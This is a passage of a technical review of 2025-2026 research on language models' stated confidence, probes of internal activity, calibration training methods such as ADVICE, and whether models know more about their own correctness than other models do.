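- A probe works, but the scores for the replies don't. The information exists and the reply doesn't use it.
- Neither works. There is nothing for a better prompt to bring out, at least nothing that a simple probe can find.

A second task, following an ant's moves on a grid, gave an example of the last kind. On long paths, the model's scores reached 0.54 and the probe reached 0.58, both close to guessing. On short paths, the probe did clearly better, at 0.70 compared with 0.59 for the model's scores.

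In the same study, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes when models wrote free answers. A probe may detect that an answer is long or that a question is about an obscure person, and neither requires access to the model. Some of Kale's gain could come from such features, because it was measured against stated confidence.

### How a model arrives at a confidence figure

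Several 2026 papers looked for the information by changing the model's internal activity. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence while answering or only when asked. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so any confidence information at the line break must have formed before the model processed the request.

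Researchers found signals inside the model that its stated confidence depends on. When they replaced the activity at the answer's tokens with an average, high ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone partly restored the ratings, while restoring it only at the next token had no effect. Copying the line break's activity from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the high rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

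Next, the researchers cut the connections that let one part of the text draw on another. With a short prompt, cutting the final position off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control cut did. Cutting the final position off from the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to form its confidence during or just after the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when asked. With a longer prompt, cutting off the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the instructions in between. Most of the evidence for stored confidence held up on other datasets, in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model.

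The stored signal contains more than token probability. Six measures based on token probability explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of the answer. But stated confidence predicted correctness on these questions slightly less well than token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so much of what it reflected beyond token probability must have had little to do with whether the answer was right.

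In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) offer one explanation of why a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signal of accuracy. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model encodes its accuracy but doesn't use that information when stating its confidence.

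Two probes whose directions are at right angles can still give readings that agree, because they can rely on different numbers inside the model that rise and fall together. The right angle is therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems. The probes also used activity from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence level.

Miao and Ungar also took the difference in a model's average activity between high and low confidence and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between these differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest asking for confidence separately, but a negative cosine alone doesn't show that stated confidence was higher for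 wrong answers.

Adding activity along the confidence direction could also raise or lower stated confidence. Using the accuracy probe to decide how much to add improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The better estimate came from that probe, which was trained on labels.

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of two small models that inflate confidence in wrong answers. The researchers took questions a model had confidently got wrong, replaced its answer with the right one, and kept the cases where confidence fell sharply. They then traced the difference to specific components, mostly in the middle and later layers. For Qwen2.5 3B, at least eight of the top ten components were the same across datasets.

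Adjusting the ten components reduced calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B. In a larger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.07. But for Llama, the setting with the lowest calibration error had a worse Brier score than a milder one (0.161 against 0.146). The stronger adjustment may have moved all the confidence figures towards the average accuracy, making them less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In all the chosen cases, the model gave its own wrong answer more confidence than the correct one, so the components may represent a preference for the answer it already favoured rather than overconfidence in general.

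### Confidence and standing by an answer

Stated confidence may still predict something about the model even if much of it is unrelated to correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them that there would be a later step. In that step, the model saw its answer and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know".

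In four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, confidence phrases predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted the model's later decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The median difference was 0.20 for numerical confidence but only 0.02 for token probability, which had a higher AUROC for correctness, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

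Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. A simpler explanation could be that stated confidence is a sincere but sometimes mistaken estimate of whether the answer is correct. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will state high confidence and then stand by the answer, so such an estimate would also predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed everything from stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the later decision, but its prediction of correctness was close to chance.

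This shows that the remainder is a poor estimate of correctness. It may still be an estimate of correctness, since a stable false belief could produce the same result. The distinction matters little to a user, because high stated confidence means the model will probably stick to the answer but is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

Some stated confidence figures can't be estimates of correctness, because they contradict each other. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model states 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990, for a total of 180%. They suggest that an unsure model tends to accept whatever claim a prompt presents. A model can also give contradictory figures for its own answers. *Read Your Own Mind* describes a model giving one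 answer with 100% confidence and a different one with 95% on the next attempt.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that a main cause of overconfidence is that a model's stated confidence doesn't depend on its answer. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence rating after each answer. For most pairs of answers, the two distributions were nearly identical. Two measures of how much each part of the text influences the rating also showed little influence from the answer. Some of the pairs may have been two wordings of one answer, or two equally implausible answers, and equal confidence is reasonable in those cases. But Xia and colleagues, who checked the answers' meanings, also found that stated confidence barely changed between different answers.

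Kim and Kang's test with supplied answers, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Even when the wrong answer was one of the benchmark's own false options, confidence in the right answer was just 8.3 points higher.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that confidence comes from the answer's tokens and collapses without them. The results probably differ because the answer was changed by different amounts. Replacing the activity at the answer's tokens with an average leaves no sensible answer, and Kim and Kang's models also gave low confidence to answers that didn't fit the question. A model can check that an answer is the right kind, and even that it is the one it favours, without being able to tell a plausible error from a correct answer.

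To make confidence depend on the answer, Seo and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same TriviaQA question. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ are the model's average confidences in the two, part of the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - (\mu_r - \mu_w)\big) + \big|1 - (\mu_r + \mu_w)\big|$$

The first term penalises the model unless its confidence in the right answer is at least $\delta$ higher than its confidence in the wrong one. The second penalises the two confidences for not adding up to 100%, so confidences of 90% and 80% incur a penalty of 0.7. Strictly, confidences in two incompatible answers should add up to at most 100%, because a third answer may be right. The table shows AUROC before and after training.

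| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.58 |

Telling the models to consider their own answer when rating it raised AUROC by less than four points, so an instruction is a poor substitute for training. ConfTuner, a rival method, trains models on a version of the Brier score without contrasting two answers. It did better than ADVICE on all three datasets for Mistral and Gemma, but worse for Llama. Models can clearly be trained to make their confidence depend on their answer, but the comparison doesn't show whether failing to do this is the main cause of overconfidence.

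### Do models know more about themselves than other models do?

Even an accurate probe may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, classified the same conclusions with an AUROC of 0.99, better than the probe on the model under test. Whether a conclusion is valid depends on the text, so a stronger model can assess it more accurately. To have privileged self-knowledge, a model would need information about its own correctness that no other model could get from the question and answer.

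In *Generalized Correctness Models*, first released in 2025, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found little sign that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's on MMLU. With the answers shown, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When the models saw only the question, neither had an advantage in predicting its own success. In one comparison, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

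Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been about as accurate as either predictor. If neither predictor beats that program, comparing their accuracy can hardly reveal a difference between them. However, Xiao and colleagues found similar results with other models and without training.

Records of past successes and failures can replace self-knowledge in predicting whether a model's answers are correct. Qwen3-8B, trained on the results of eight models together, predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained on that model's results alone. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Much of what makes a question hard is apparently common to many models. The jointly trained Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.265 higher than Llama 3 70B's own confidence achieved, although Llama had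 no such training.

Because models tend to find the same questions hard, tests could also miss a small amount of self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on either a model's own activity on a question or another model's, to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On complete test sets, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that detected whether the other model would succeed was usually right about the first one too.

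Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted whether its answer was correct better than another model's activity did, by about 5%, in all nine comparisons. In maths it had no advantage. The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, which would fit a model retrieving facts from its own memory. Success in maths may depend more on the problem itself, which is available to every model.

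This test probably exaggerates the practical value of self-knowledge. On the selected questions, the first model always fails when the other succeeds, so any sign of the other's success misleads the outside probe. Part of the 5% gap could therefore come from the outside probe doing worse rather than the inside probe doing better. Still, if neither model's activity contained anything specific to it, we would not expect the gap to favour the model's own probe every time. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Yang and colleagues (2026) also found a small model-specific part in trained forecasts.

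The two results are compatible. A model's internal activity contains a good deal of information about how hard a question is, which could also come from other models, and a little about whether this particular model knows the fact. Prompting the model often fails to elicit either kind of information.

### Training repeated answers into stated confidence

If a model's repeated answers reveal information that its stated confidence leaves out, training might teach the model to include that information in a single reply. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes an earlier version of this idea. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, used the share that were correct as the target confidence, and trained the model only on the confidence figure, not on its reasoning or answer.

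Cacioli's attempt on Gemma 3 4B, outlined earlier, failed at first and succeeded when he stopped filtering the training questions. The filter did so much harm because the model's ten answers to a question were usually all right or all wrong. Of the 2,000 training questions, the model got 963 right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times, leaving only 308 in between. Most of the 1,107 questions that passed the filter therefore had the highest target, 95%.

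The result also depends on an answer key, because the targets are based on how many answers were right, not how many matched each other. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times to one of the 729 questions, its target was 5%. A target based on agreement alone would have been 95%, and training would have strengthened the mistake. Cacioli doesn't report how often the model repeated a wrong answer all ten times. The answer key gives the method the same advantage over a plain prompt that a probe has, but the method's AUROC of 0.774 was still slightly below the 0.805 of the last-layer probe fitted on the same 2,000 questions.

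The failed first attempt lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by about as much as the second. Learning from wrong answers can't be the main cause of the drop, since the first attempt used only questions with a right answer. Cacioli trained the model on both the answer and the confidence figure, so training on the figure alone, as in the 2025 paper, might lower accuracy less.

On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Better confidence does not easily explain such a large gain in accuracy. The gain may be partly due to format, because the versions replied in different formats and Cacioli used a separate program to read each one. On TriviaQA questions of medium difficulty, which the original model got right in four to seven of ten attempts, the trained confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before.
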